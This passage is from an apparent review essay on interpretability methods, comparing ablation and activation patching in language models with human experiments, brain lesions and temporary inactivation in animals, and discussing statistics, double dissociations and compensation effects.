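Interventions on activations are also more precise than changes to instructions or wording. In most experiments with people, the researcher changes something outside the person and hopes that it changes only one thing inside. Experiments that use prompts to study models have the same difficulty. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of changing a patient's gender in a prompt. Any wording of that change also alters other features of the text, which may cause the result instead of gender. Similarly, Lin (2025) notes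 in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that if a prompt raises the price of a product from $5 to $8, the model may infer that the whole market has changed.

A researcher can leave the prompt unchanged and shift a model's activation along one direction at one token. But this numerical precision doesn't guarantee that the edit changes only one psychological variable. If the researcher found the direction by comparing prompts that differed in both number and topic, the edit may change both.

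Researchers can also test every component of a model, which nobody could do with a person's brain. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so altering each one separately on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 altered runs and 1,000 ordinary ones. But these runs cover only single heads, and removing heads one at a time can miss those that have backups. There are 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets.

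Testing every component also produces more false positives. If none of the 144 heads had any average effect over the prompts of interest, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about seven of them on average. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components tested. Lin recommends deciding in advance which few comparisons count as the main test and treating the rest as exploratory.

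### Fresh starts and exact replication

If each trial starts with an empty context, the order of the trials makes no difference, because a model doesn't learn from one trial to the next. But presenting twenty sentences in one conversation can produce something very much like practice or carry-over. Lin advises resetting the context between conditions, which is impossible with people.

Other laboratories can repeat a model experiment exactly, provided they have the same weights, prompts and code. This makes errors much easier to find than in psychology, where a second laboratory has to recruit different participants. But new participants also test whether the finding extends beyond the original group, whereas an exact rerun provides no evidence about other models or prompts.

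All of these advantages depend on having the weights. Lin's guide therefore says that research using language models as cognitive models needs open ones. If a company keeps its weights private, its own staff can intervene on activations, but outsiders can only change the prompt and study the answer. They may also be unable to repeat that experiment later, because a model can change while keeping the same name. Lin cites a comparison in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed quite differently on several tasks.

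### Experiments that would harm people

Researchers aren't allowed to damage a healthy person's ability to produce grammatical sentences to see which other abilities fail. They can briefly disturb brain activity with magnetic stimulation, but they can't switch off arbitrary sets of neurons or continue the disruption until language breaks down. They can do both to a language model and then restore it.

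The ethical argument is especially strong for language because there is no good animal substitute. Trott notes that objections to animal research concern both the animals' suffering and whether the results apply to people. Vision researchers can weigh the harm to a rat against what they learn from a visual system somewhat like ours, but studying rats can't answer most questions about how people understand sentences.

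Models also permit experiments on upbringing that nobody could perform on a child. Lin describes one in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still handled new phrases of this kind well above chance, apparently by generalising from related ones such as "a few days". (This involves training new models, so it isn't a reversible intervention.)

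The guide assumes that language models are not sentient and need no protection from harm. This is disputed.

### What experiments with people keep

Psychologists who experiment on people are studying the system they want to explain. If a memory load makes participants produce more agreement errors, that is a finding about human sentence production, even if the mechanism remains unclear, whereas the same errors in an ablated model would be a finding about the model.

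Experiments with people also sample a population, though often badly. Trott points out that psycholinguists rely heavily on English-speaking university students, who are a limited "model organism" for humanity. Psychologists can still improve such a sample by recruiting older people, speakers of other languages or people who never went to university, but not by adding more language models.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how far apart simulated and real individuals can be. The study used GPT-3.5 to answer a British survey about rising prices, giving the model each real respondent's age, income, region and other details. It describes being able to observe the same simulated respondent with and without information about current inflation as a major advantage. This lets researchers calculate an effect for each respondent.

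With the most random setting tested, the simulated respondents put inflation over the past year at 9.1% on average, close to the real respondents' 8.7%. But the correlation between individual simulated answers and the matching people's answers was only 0.05, and it was no higher at any other setting. We can observe a simulated respondent both with and without a treatment, but there is little reason to think that the difference equals the treatment's effect on the real person. This experiment changed the model's prompts, but the same problem would arise if researchers changed its activations.

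Psychologists have spent decades checking what their tests measure in people, but the same test may measure something else in a model. Lin describes a false-belief task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. If ablating a component lowered a model's score on such a test, we couldn't conclude that the component was involved in reasoning about beliefs, because the score may depend on particular phrases.

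Lin's later workflow is stricter about this than the guide's remark on "converging evidence". It requires interventions such as ablation or patching when researchers present a model as a cognitive model. It also requires evidence that the test is reliable and measures the intended ability. For direct comparisons between model and human scores, Lin also asks for evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same level of ability in both.

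### A thousand prompts are not a thousand participants

A researcher who ablates an attention head on 1,000 prompts and measures the effect each time has 1,000 observations of one model. Lin compares this to one participant reading 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations of one person. Analysing them as if they came from 40 people is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from that model's range of answers, but they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are. Treating them as participants makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

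What the researcher can generalise to depends on what the experiment sampled. With one model and many prompts, the natural target is other prompts of the same kind. If $d_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$, the average effect and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the effects and $n$ is the number of *independent* prompts. Running each prompt ten times doesn't turn 1,000 prompts into 10,000, because the nine extra runs return the same logits. If the researcher measures generated text instead, repeated runs do differ, but they give information about the randomness of sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one answer per prompt mixes this randomness up with the effect of the prompt.

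Prompts are often less independent than they look. Suppose the researcher made the 1,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, with 100 choices of nouns for each. If effects within a template have a correlation of 0.3, a standard formula gives the number of independent prompts to which they are equivalent:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1000}{1 + (100-1)\times 0.3} \approx 33$$

Errors of this kind can be even larger in real data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that counting every row of one measurement as independent would exaggerate the sample size more than a hundredfold. The paper therefore usually counts prompts instead, but it reports analysing one set of results by row, which gave about two and a half times as many observations as its rule allowed.

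Using many prompts won't help if they are the wrong ones. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes Clark's 1973 argument about psycholinguistics. In his example, one experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds a significantly higher score for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the reverse. Both have tested enough people, but neither can draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, because each treated the choice of words as if it didn't matter. The same can happen with prompts, and testing more models on the same prompts wouldn't fix it.

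To generalise beyond one trained network, researchers need copies trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small designs. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. A claim about a particular middle-layer head may therefore fail in another copy with the same design and training text, and a claim about a direction in the residual stream is more likely to hold.

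Some features do carry over between models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, the family that includes the model Solinsky and Pakhomov studied. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly all of these models, though their positions varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured attention patterns without intervening on the heads, so the results are evidence about which tokens the heads attend to, but not yet about their function.

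Generalising to language models as a class requires testing a sample of different models. Lin suggests about 20 for a statistical analysis that treats models as the sampled units, and says that results from fewer than five should be taken to describe only those models. Schiffman's study of grammatical number used six models and Qin and colleagues' study of family relationships used 11, so both fall between these figures. The models' agreement is encouraging, but many current models have similar designs and training text, so they are hardly independent.

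### Stating what an effect is an average over

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, from July 2026, makes researchers state what they are generalising over before they report a result. It defines the effect as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

$X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. So $\theta$ is the average score over all the inputs and interventions the claim is supposed to cover. The method puts a confidence interval around the estimate of $\theta$.

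Ordinary confidence intervals require the researcher to choose the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. After 2,000 runs, the simplest version extends 0.07 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary interval of the same type. A second version is narrower when scores vary little, and in the GPT-2 experiment it extended about 0.005 either side.

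That experiment used GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt, and measured recovery as in ordinary activation patching. Average recovery for each set was between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head set, 102 runs were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the average was at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. The simpler method needed 1,875 runs for 0.90 and hadn't reached 0.95 after 2,000.

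The three-head set recovered 0.964, almost as much as the set of 13, so the larger set's high recovery is weak evidence that its other ten heads are needed. The score also counts recovery above 1 as 1 and recovery below 0 as 0, which keeps the statistics simple but hides cases where restoring the heads overshoots or makes the answer worse.

The choice of interventions can matter much more than the number of runs. In another experiment, Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified network kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of having its value swapped for its value on another image, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Reporting either figure without the swapping rate would be misleading.

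Asiaee is clear that the method is for estimation, not identification. It can establish that average recovery is above 0.95 for a stated set of prompts and interventions, but not that the restored heads are the mechanism the model uses. The GPT-2 result also comes from a single trained network, so even a very narrow interval does not show what a copy trained from another seed would do.

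## How do they compare with brain lesions and temporary inactivation?

Neuroscientists have argued for well over a century about what damage to a part of the brain reveals about that part, and Lin uses the reasoning of lesion studies to argue for intervening on language models. An ablation in a model is much more precise than a stroke, but several well-known mistakes in lesion research came from the reasoning rather than from imprecise damage, and researchers still make them with reversible methods.

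### Inference from lesions

The basic evidence from a lesion is a dissociation: a patient with damage to one area does badly on one task but normally on another. This is weak evidence by itself, because the first task may be harder. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) points out that a single dissociation can't show whether the damage affected one specific process or lowered performance more generally. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to area B does the reverse.

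Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, read all regular and made-up words correctly, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "tint". Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two ways of reading aloud, one that looks up known words and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds.

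Inferring a theory of normal reading from two patients requires assumptions, two of which Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986. The first is that people share one cognitive architecture before the damage. Otherwise, KT and WB might differ only because they had always read differently. The second is that damage only removes parts of that architecture. If a patient has since developed a new way of reading, their errors will reflect that new way rather than what the lesion removed.

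In 1994, Martha Farah drew attention to a third assumption, which she called locality, that the undamaged parts go on working as they did before. She argued that it often fails because the parts of the brain interact so much that damage to one changes what the others do. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, disagreed, arguing that damaged networks threaten the idea of strongly separate modules rather than locality.

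Patients rarely fit these assumptions well. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) notes that stroke damage follows the blood supply and almost never the borders between functional areas, and that researchers typically see patients days, weeks or years later, when the brain may have reorganised. Almost no patient has taken the same tests before the injury. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (Klink, Aubry and colleagues, 2021) adds that small lesions can change the connections between distant parts of the brain.

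Careful surgery on animals helps, but it can still mislead. When surgeons removed the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys by suction, the animals had difficulty learning that a reward had moved from one object to another. Many researchers concluded that this kind of learning was one of the area's functions. Later experiments used a toxin that kills the area's neurons but spares the nerve fibres passing through it, and most of the difficulty disappeared. It returned when the researchers used suction on a small part of the area to target those fibres, which showed that the deficit had come from cutting the connections of other regions.

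### What a double dissociation proves

A double dissociation does rule something out. Suppose that performance on both tasks depends on one quantity $q$, such as a general capacity for concentration, and that having more of it never makes either score worse. Write $f(q)$ for the score on task 1 and $g(q)$ for the score on task 2. Now suppose that patient A scores higher than patient B on task 1, and patient B scores higher than patient A on task 2. Then

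$$f(q_A) > f(q_B) \;\Rightarrow\; q_A > q_B$$

$$g(q_B) > g(q_A) \;\Rightarrow\; q_B > q_A$$

Bullinaria reports two patients with opposite reading deficits. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% and 67%. A single quantity that improves reading of both kinds of word can't explain these scores, because the abstract words would imply that CAV had more of it and the concrete words that PW did, which can't both be true. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) give this proof for measures of visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, and it works just as well for patients and tasks.

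The proof compares the two patients with each other on each task, so it isn't enough for each patient to do better on a different task. Suppose A scores 90 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, while B scores 20 and 40. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both. A single quantity can easily produce that pattern if performance on task 1 falls more steeply as the quantity runs low. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

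Even a true crossover falls short of proving that each task has its own module. Here is an invented system with two parts, $a$ and $b$, which both contribute to both tasks:

$$\text{task 1} = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad \text{task 2} = 0.3a + 0.7b$$

With both parts intact ($a = b = 1$), both scores are 1. Damage that reduces $a$ to 0.2 lowers the scores to 0.44 and 0.76, and the same damage to $b$ gives 0.76 and 0.44. The crossover is perfect even though neither part is a module for either task. The proof establishes only that the scores depend on more than one thing. Bullinaria cites a list of other systems without modules that can give dissociations when damaged, including maps in which neighbouring tissue handles neighbouring parts of the input.

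The assumption that more of a resource never hurts can also fail. Zavaglia and colleagues describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a second lesion, on the other side in the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes), partly restores it. Someone who saw only the second lesion's effect might conclude that the function of the superior colliculus is to impair vision.

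### Lesions in artificial networks

Around 1990, researchers began using small neural networks in this debate because they could build a system whose parts they knew, damage it, and see which conclusions the usual reasoning led to.

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published an early example in 1991. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, in which patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of these patients also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". It is hard to explain why the two kinds of error occur together so often if each comes from damage to a different component of the reading system. Hinton and Shallice trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning and then damaged it. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) recounts that the damaged network made semantic errors, visual errors and errors that were both.

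The network made a rough first estimate of a word's meaning and then settled into the nearest of several stable patterns, or attractors, each of which was the meaning of one word. Damage could make it settle into a neighbouring pattern, which explains the "ocean" error. Words with similar spellings also tend to produce similar first estimates, so the damaged network could end up at a word that only looked like the right one. Damage to a single part could therefore cause both kinds of error.

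Plaut and Shallice tried other network designs and another learning procedure to find out which features of the original model mattered. They also added a stage that turned meanings into sounds, and gave concrete words richer meanings than abstract ones. One of their networks learned 40 words, with 32 units for letters, 98 for hand-chosen features of meaning and 61 for sounds. Small layers of 10 units each connected these groups, and included "clean-up" units that helped the network settle into the correct meaning.

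Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, used damage to this kind of network to challenge the standard inference. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mostly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mostly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* observes that, on the usual reasoning, this would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words, which the network did not have. Concrete words had more features for the clean-up units to work with, so they relied more on those units, while abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters. This is the two-part formula above, except that training, rather than a person, set the unequal contributions.

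Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two routes did contribute differently, as the lesions showed.

In networks that spread everything over a single layer, by contrast, Bullinaria and Chater found in 1995 that crossed deficits were common when the network was small and vanished when it was larger. The remaining deficits all went one way, in that irregular items were more fragile than equally frequent regular ones. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module. Bullinaria compared each connection's contribution to an output unit with the total from all connections. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total because others cancelled them out, so removing one could change the output drastically. Very few contributions were larger than the total in networks with 100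 hidden units.

Chance can also produce striking dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism, and attributes them to the two ends of an ordinary bell curve. If we damage enough copies of a network at random, a few will seem to have lost mainly one ability, and a few others mainly the other. This is a concern for neuropsychology because the patients who become famous are those with the most dramatic dissociations.

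Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. That seems right, and it applies equally to language models. If ablating one set of neurons damages grammar and ablating another damages arithmetic, the two sets contribute differently to the two tasks, but this doesn't settle whether the model has a module for grammar.

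### Silencing tissue for a while

Temporary inactivation removes some of the problems that come from the permanence of lesions. Researchers have four main ways to do it:

- **Cooling:** A surgeon places a small loop against the surface of the brain, and cold fluid running through it reduces the firing of the neurons underneath. This takes several minutes, and firing may need up to an hour to recover.
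- **Drugs:** Muscimol, the usual choice, mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. An injection takes 10 to 20 minutes to work fully and wears off after a few hours.
- **Light:** Researchers use a virus or breeding to give neurons a light-sensitive protein, and can then silence them within milliseconds. This is called optogenetics.
- **Magnetic stimulation:** A coil held against the scalp induces currents in the tissue below, with effects that last from milliseconds to many minutes. Unlike the other three, it is routine in people.

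The advantage of temporary inactivation is that one animal can provide both the baseline and the silenced condition. Researchers can alternate the conditions between sessions, or even between single trials if they use light to silence the area, so the brain has little time to reorganise. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, add that connected areas keep their normal activity between sessions, whereas they may waste away after a permanent lesion. Temporary inactivation is much closer to ablating a language model than a stroke is.

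None of these methods gives complete control. Drugs and cold spread beyond the target, light may not reach all of it, and some neurons in a silenced area usually keep firing. Magnetic stimulation reaches only the parts of the cortex near the skull, and depending on the settings it can increase activity instead of suppressing it. Bell and Bultitude give an example where its effects contradicted the evidence from patients. People with permanent damage to the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps to control eye movements, are worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, but magnetic stimulation of the same area made healthy people better at it.

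### When the lesion does no harm but the silencing does

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports a conflict of this kind under much tighter control. The researchers taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They already knew that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex. But when they injected a tiny amount of muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed, even though the drug silenced a far smaller volume than the earlier lesions had destroyed. One of these rats later had its motor cortex removed, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as ever.

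If the motor cortex times the lever presses, that explains the effect of the injection but not the recovery after the lesion. Practice can't explain the recovery either, because the lesioned rats hadn't been doing the task in the meantime. To find out why the two results differed, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits neuroscientists know much better. In these birds, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area that times the song.

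Five birds had Nif destroyed on both sides of the brain. When they first sang again, two days later, their songs were close to normal. Five other birds had Nif silenced with muscimol. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs became the kind of babble that young birds produce, with syllable lengths that resembled those of birds without an HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, did not change the song, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

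Most operations stop a bird from singing for a day or two, which hides what happens in the meantime. Otchy and colleagues therefore put electrodes into both areas and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were awake and moving. In four of the 11 birds, the lesion destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity in those four dropped sharply at once, then recovered over several hours. They began to sing again after an hour or so. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, and HVC's activity during singing was quite unlike its earlier pattern. By the second day, both the song and the earlier HVC pattern had returned. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed.

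So HVC could produce the song without Nif, but not in the first hours after losing Nif's input. In a computer simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons that trigger one another, removing the input left many neurons just below their firing threshold, and the chain stopped early. When the simulated neurons adjusted their own sensitivity, the chain ran to the end again. Otchy and colleagues say that their results fit this explanation but don't exclude others.

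They call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if the area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult bird's song. An experimenter who had only the muscimol results would very likely have called Nif instructive, because the effect was immediate, the experiment had proper controls and the drug wears off.

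### When the brain makes up the difference

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an area doesn't contribute to a behaviour because silencing it appears to do nothing, when other areas may have taken over.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced an area called LIP on one side of the brain in four macaques. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking towards one side. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, each monkey chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before.

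In most sessions, the bias had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Yet the neurons stayed silent throughout. At the end, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. The monkeys had learned to compensate in the decision task, although the inactivation still affected them.

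Two earlier studies silenced LIP and found only a tiny bias or none. Jeurissen and colleagues inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue, and suspect the earlier experiments left enough working neurons for the animals to compensate quickly. Averaging over a long session would also have diluted an effect that was large at the start.

Compensation can be much faster than this. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, an area that responds to motion, while two macaques judged the direction of moving dots. The light came on in a random half of the trials, so each session contained its own control. Suppression biased choices away from the direction the cluster preferred. In the ten longest sessions, the bias was equivalent to changing the motion strength by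 3.5 percentage points during the first 500 trials and only 0.7 afterwards, although the suppression was no weaker.

Even within those first 500 trials, the effect depended on how long the dots and the light lasted. The bias was 4.7 points on trials shorter than about 350 milliseconds and 0.6 on longer ones, which was too small to tell apart from zero. Long and short trials came in random order, so the monkeys couldn't know in advance how long a trial would last. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect something odd about the signals from MT and turn to other sources.

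In the eye-movement system, lesions and temporary inactivation pointed to different conclusions. Bell and Bultitude describe experiments in which monkeys that lost either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus had only passing difficulty with rapid eye movements, while losing both caused lasting difficulty. This suggested two independent routes, either of which is enough. Another group temporarily inactivated the superior colliculus with lidocaine and stimulated the frontal eye field electrically. If the routes were independent, the eyes should have moved as usual, but in about half the cases they didn't move at all, and in the rest their landing points were unusually variable.

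Bell and Bultitude think each structure can take over the other's role, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. The lidocaine experiment alone can't settle this, because numbing the superior colliculus may also have disturbed brainstem circuits that both routes use, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC.

Normal behaviour also doesn't mean that the original mechanism has come back. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in a song area of adult birds. This badly disrupted the birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The songs then returned almost to their original form, although some activity in the area was still abnormal.

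### Combining short and long silencing

If brief silencing and permanent lesions can each mislead, one solution is to do both, reversibly, in the same animal. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, did this with the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. The experiment had three stages:

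1. Light silenced V1 on about a third of the trials. On those trials the mice became much worse at detecting the patterns.
2. The light stayed on for whole sessions of about an hour, on six consecutive days. By the first full day, the mice were doing about as well as they normally did with V1 working.
3. The light again came on in only a third of the trials, and the deficit returned on the same day.

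Quintana and colleagues reason that if V1 were merely permissive, later areas would have adjusted to its absence during the second stage, and brief silencing should then have been harmless. Because brief silencing did cause harm, they conclude that V1 is the default source of visual information for this task, and that other areas can replace it when it stays silent. The mice did not start each day of the second stage badly, as they should have if the later areas had adjusted but gone back to normal between sessions. The argument is good but not conclusive, since it depends on how quickly those areas adjust and whether they can switch between two settings.

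### A removable disturbance can still act indirectly

The Nif problem can also arise in language models. Suppose an attention head adds almost the same vector to the residual stream whatever the subject of the sentence is, and the later layers learned during training to work with that vector present. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero for one run, the later layers may no longer distinguish "keys" from "key", and the model may choose the wrong verb. The head affects the verb, so the component claim is true, but the head carries no information about number, which makes it permissive in Otchy and colleagues' terms.

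Comparing temporary with permanent damage was informative for Nif, but it isn't for a language model. A finch's brain adjusted to the loss of Nif over two days, which showed that HVC could do without Nif's input. A language model's weights don't adjust themselves, so ablating a head for one run gives exactly the same output on the same prompt as ablating it permanently. A researcher could retrain the model without the head, but the result would be a different model.

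Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is a better test, though it would be very hard to do in a brain. Mean ablation keeps the constant vector that later layers rely on, so if the model still gets the verb right under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, the head was probably permissive. The model may never produce the average activation in normal use, but resample ablation avoids this problem.

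Compensation can also hide a component's role. When an attention head is ablated, backup heads can take over within the same run. Knowing all of a system's connections doesn't remove these difficulties, as neuroscientists found when they disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time.

The model is clearly the worst of the systems compared here only in its relevance to people, and animals have limits there too. According to Slonina and colleagues, rodents can still tell where a sound comes from when their auditory cortex is silenced, while cats and monkeys become very bad at it.

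| | Lesions in patients | Temporary inactivation in animals | Magnetic stimulation in people | Interventions on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | Damage follows blood vessels or the injury, not functional borders | From small clusters of neurons (light) to large areas (cooling); the exact extent is hard to check | A patch of cortex near the skull; the exact site is uncertain | Any chosen number, exactly, though one activation may carry several kinds of information |
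| **Spread to other parts** | Cut fibres disconnect distant areas, and connected areas may waste away | Areas that lose their input may stop working normally | Connected areas may change too, and activity may rise or fall | Later layers process the altered activation |
| **Recovery** | Over days to years, with reorganisation and relearning | Tissue recovers in milliseconds to hours; behaviour may recover while it is still silent | Milliseconds to many minutes | Complete on the next run; no relearning, but backup parts may compensate during the run |
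| **Repeatability** | Each lesion is unique, and a baseline from before the damage is rare | Many sessions, but the animal learns from them | Many sessions, but the person learns from them | Unlimited, from the same starting state |
| **Knowledge of the wiring** | Partial | Partial, though good for a few circuits such as birdsong | Partial | Complete, but the function of most parts is unknown |
| **Relevance to people** | Direct, if the patient's brain was typical before the damage | Depends on how similar the species is; very limited for language | Direct | Indirect; needs separate evidence about people |

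## When does a changed output show what a component does?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the microprocessor from an early Atari games console. They chose it because engineers understand it completely, so anyone can check whether the methods give the right answer. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game.

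Suppose that removing a certain transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games tested. The removal does cause the failure, and anyone with the simulation can reproduce it, but the transistor's function is not to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording explain that transistors carry out small parts of simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. Donkey Kong needs this one to start, and the other two games happen not to. With a different set of games, removing the same transistor might have stopped all of them or none. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

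The other two groups are just as hard to interpret. Disabling a transistor that distributes the clock signal would stop every game, although that transistor computes nothing about any of them. One of the 1,565 transistors might be essential for keeping score, but testing only whether the game starts would not show this.

An attention head that a language model needs for subject-verb agreement, but not for arithmetic or translation, may not be specialized for agreement, just as a transistor that a microprocessor needs to run Donkey Kong, but not other games, may not be specialized for Donkey Kong. Even a perfectly precise intervention can mislead if it puts the model into a state that never normally occurs or works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Other components can also compensate for the intervention, and the chosen measure or prompts may not reveal what the component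 does.

### Unnatural internal states

Zero ablation is the obvious case of an intervention that can change the output simply because later layers never normally receive the replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure how far a replacement goes. They take two matched prompts and put any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

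Here $m$ is the midpoint between the activation's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is unchanged, at $\lambda = 0$ it equals $m$, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value from the other prompt. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 or below $-1$ moves the activation outside the range between its values on the two prompts.

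Suppose an activation is 10 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 8 after "The key to the cabinet". Swapping 8 into the plural run gives $\lambda = -1$, as it should. Setting the activation to zero in that run gives $2 \times 9 / (-2) = -9$, so zero ablation replaces the plural signal with a singular one nine times as strong instead of removing the information about number. In the singular run, zero ablation gives $\lambda = +9$, which exaggerates the correct signal. A researcher might conclude that the component is essential for plural verbs and interferes with singular ones, even though it serves both equally.

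Mean ablation is safer but can go wrong in the same way. If the activations for another pair of nouns are 9.6 and 9.4, replacing 9.6 with an overall average of 9 gives $\lambda = -5$, because the two natural values are so close together.

Ahmad and colleagues used true and false statements to test how later components in four models respond along this scale. Between −1 and 1, the responses were close to a straight line. Beyond −1 they levelled off, so an experiment in that range is a poor guide to what the same components do in ordinary use. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes 2026 work by Grant and colleagues, who found that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and switch on hidden pathways.

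Researchers usually keep a changed activation realistic by taking its new value from a real input, or by shifting it gradually within its natural range. The new value may still be unrealistic in combination with the other activations. For example, patching one activation from a plural input into a run on a singular input gives the later layers a mixture of signals that perhaps no sentence would produce. Researchers can't avoid this entirely, because the experiment requires changing one part while leaving the rest alone.

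### Compensation within a run

Suppose two components, A and B, add to the score of the correct verb. A contributes 2. B comes later in the network and contributes 2 minus whatever A contributes.

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

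Component A normally produces the whole output, but removing it changes nothing. Removing component B changes nothing either, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect, which includes the responses of all later components, from its direct effect, which is measured with everything else held at its normal value. Component A has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 2.

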